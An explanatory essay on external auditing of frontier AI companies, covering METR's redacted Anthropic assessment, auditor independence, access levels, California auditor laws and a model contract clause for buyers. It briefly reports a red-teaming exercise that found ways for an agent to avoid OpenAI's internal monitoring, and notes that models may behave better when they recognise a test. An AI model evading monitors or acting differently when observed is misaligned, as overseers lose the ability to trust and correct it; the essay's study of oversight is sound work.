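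In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers could check little of the reasoning. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other AI developers. METR freely published its highest-level conclusions about risk and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

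Redactions mattered much less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The October assessment examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which involves the company's most valuable secrets. Deeper access can therefore teach the assessor much more while requiring the public to take more on trust.

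That makes the assessor's independence more important. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR has.

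The last point is the strongest because METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent, whereas a bank examiner works for the government and can return without the bank's consent. Anthropic could end the arrangement after a critical report, though it would get bad publicity. The argument about social ties is a weaker reason to dismiss METR's findings, since METR has now publicly contradicted Anthropic on a matter the company cares about. However, one disagreement does not prove independence.

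Payment creates a similar problem, because an assessor that depends on providers' fees has a reason to keep them happy. Anthropic's criteria require that evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Unpaid work avoids the conflict but relies on donors, and probably cannot support yearly audits of every large provider. Providers could instead pay into a common fund from which a public body hires the assessors, so that companies would not choose their own.

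Few people know enough to do this work, and they often move between companies, nonprofits and government. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie study of SB 53, had 13 authors. One has since joined Anthropic, another has joined Cal OES, and one of the study's advisers now works at OpenAI. Nothing suggests that these ties biased the study. Because such moves are common, a rule against all past ties would exclude many of the best-qualified assessors. Disclosure and a waiting period, both of which are in OpenAI's protocols, are more practical.

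### What limited access hides

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. A model may do harm inside the company developing it long before release, as in the Hugging Face incident. Much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures rather than on the model alone. And a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

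Apollo draws partly on *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Casper, Ezell and colleagues, which compares different levels of access. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and read the outputs. This can reveal failures, but finding none is weak evidence that the model will not fail on some input nobody tried. White-box access to the model's internals allows stronger attacks and lets the auditor retrain the model to see whether a dangerous ability is hidden. The paper also argues for access to documents, code and the developer's own test results, which can help an auditor decide where to look.

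METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* reported in October on a three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which two researchers from METR and Redwood Research found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs at all when their work began, which they could not have discovered by prompting the finished model. A similar three-week exercise on some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR.

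Outside assessors need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, made this point when Anthropic announced its programme, EconoTimes reported. Tests are particularly difficult to repeat when the company has redacted the evidence and keeps the model in-house.

### California's auditors

All these arrangements are voluntary. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but does not require them to use any. Two newer California laws could support firmer arrangements. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations that can assess AI systems and models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors who check compliance with state law and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

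The two laws address weaknesses in the present system. A hospital hiring an AI auditor has no easy way to tell an expert from a consultant with little experience, and a registry would help. Standards of independence could settle the argument about METR's social ties by defining which ties disqualify an auditor. But as the California governor's office describes them, neither law requires providers to give auditors access.

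The state's November report recommends requiring companies to undergo independent safety testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. If the legislature agrees, the registry and the verification organisations will already exist, but legislators will still have to decide who pays the assessors and what the assessors may publish. The first results from Anthropic suggest that publication will be the harder question.

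### A model clause

A buyer can negotiate audit rights without waiting for new laws. The clause below is an invented example for a business that uses a model in work where mistakes can injure people. A lawyer would need to adapt it to the contract and the country.

| Choice | Proposed term | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A harmful answer, a suspected breach of contract or a regulator's request | A supplier that demands proof of fault before it releases the evidence |
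| Notice | 24 hours to preserve logs, seven days for records, 30 days for a routine audit | Logs that the supplier deletes during the notice period |
| Scope | Whatever is necessary to explain the event, except model weights and other customers' data | An audit limited to privacy |
| Logs and staff | Copies of the customer's own records, and an interview with an engineer within 14 days | Logs that nobody at the customer can interpret |
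| Frequency | One routine audit a year; no limit after a harmful event | A supplier that refuses because it had an audit in January |
| Cost | Customer's own logs free; customer pays for routine audits; supplier pays if an audit finds a serious breach | A price that deters small customers |
| Confidentiality | An independent auditor may see secrets and give the customer only the conclusions | A refusal to show anything because part of it is secret |
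| Right to publish | Immediate warnings to people at risk; other findings after 30 days, without trade secrets | A customer that cannot warn others |
| Deadline to fix faults | A plan within 14 days and a repair within 30; the faulty function stays off until then | An audit that ends in a report nobody acts on |
| Remedy | Lower fees for each day of delay, and a right to leave without penalty | A breach that costs the supplier nothing |

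The conditions for starting an audit should be easy to meet. If a clause requires evidence of a breach, the customer often can't invoke it, because it needs the logs to find out whether anyone was at fault. To discourage frivolous requests, the contract could require the customer to name a particular conversation or a defined period.

The supplier also needs protection from the auditor. An auditor paid a bonus for each fault would have an incentive to report too many. A flat fee avoids this, and a neutral expert can decide whether a breach was serious enough for the supplier to pay.

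Redactions also need independent review. When Anthropic published a redacted report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6, it gave METR the full version, and METR (2026) assessed the scope of the redactions and the reasons for them. A contract could likewise let the supplier redact what it considers secret but require it to give the auditor the full report, so that the auditor can tell the customer whether the redactions were justified.

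The remedy matters because ordinary damages may be small. Anthropic's commercial terms limit most liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and exclude indirect losses. A customer that paid $40,000 in that period could normally recover no more than that, however much an incident cost it. Fee reductions for each day of delay are easier to enforce than a claim for damages, and the customer's right to end the contract matters most to a supplier that hopes to renew it.

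### A hospital asks for the logs of a harmful answer

Suppose a hospital buys a chatbot for discharged patients through a cloud host's marketplace. A software company built the chatbot, and the host runs the underlying model. On 2 March the chatbot tells a patient to stop taking her blood thinner before a visit to the dentist. She has a stroke. The hospital hears about the conversation on 22 March. If the software company and the host both delete logs after 30 days, the logs of this conversation will disappear on 1 April, so the hospital has ten days to obtain them.

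| Record | Who probably has it | Right under ordinary terms | Under the model clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's messages and the answers | Software company, perhaps also the host | Good, since the hospital is responsible for the patient's data | Copy by 29 March |
| Standing instructions and any documents the program added | Software company | Unclear | Copy by 29 March |
| Model version and filter decisions | Host or provider | Weak | Copy by 29 March |
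| Similar wrong answers given to others | Software company, host or provider | None | A count from the independent auditor |

Under the usual privacy addenda, the hospital could ask for certificates, but these would contain no information about the stroke. It could start a dispute, but if the contract followed Anthropic's commercial terms, the two sides would first have up to 45 days to settle it informally. That period would end on 6 May, five weeks after the logs had gone. The terms would still allow the hospital to seek an urgent court order, but this would be expensive for obtaining a single conversation.

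Under the model clause, the hospital sends its request on 22 March and the deletion stops by the next day. This works only if each contract in the chain contains the clause. If it appears only in the hospital's contract with the software company, the hospital will get the conversation and the standing instructions, but may never learn which version of the model replied. Before signing, the hospital should ask to see the matching clause in the software company's contract with the host.

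Without logs, the hospital may not be able to reproduce a fault by asking the chatbot the same question again. A rare fault may take hundreds of attempts to appear, as in tests of a repaired model, and the chatbot's instructions or underlying model may have changed since the incident.

The logs can also show who needs to act. If the model left out a warning because the software company had told it to avoid alarming patients, the company has to rewrite its instructions. If the instructions were sound but the host had switched to a new model version on 1 March, the provider needs to examine that version, and every other hospital that uses it needs a warning. If the patient had asked about a different medicine with a similar name, the hospital may need to change its patient leaflet.

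### Secrets, other customers and cost

Suppliers will object that logs and system details are trade secrets. This argument is weak for the conversation itself, which the hospital's patient has already seen in full. It is stronger for the exact score at which a filter blocks an answer, because an attacker could use that number. The independent auditor can examine the score and tell the hospital whether the filter worked as designed. The hospital then has to trust the auditor, as METR's readers do, but on a much narrower question.

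The privacy of other customers is a better reason for limits. To find out whether the chatbot gave the same advice elsewhere, someone has to search other hospitals' conversations. An auditor could run the search and report only that it found, say, 14 similar answers at five hospitals, which the software company would then contact. A very small count can identify someone, so the auditor might report "fewer than five" instead.

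Cost is the most serious objection for small buyers. A full audit might cost $60,000, more than a small hospital pays for the chatbot. If 300 hospitals shared one, each would pay $200. A shared audit can test what the hospitals have in common, such as the host's security and the model's answers to standard medical questions, but it will not cover the instructions one hospital added for its own patients.

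Suppliers may refuse the whole clause to a customer that spends $10,000 a year, and they will raise prices to cover the cost of any audit rights they grant. A small hospital should then give up the yearly inspection first and keep its rights to have logs preserved and to receive free copies of its own records. Those rights require only a few hours of an engineer's time from the supplier, and only after an incident.
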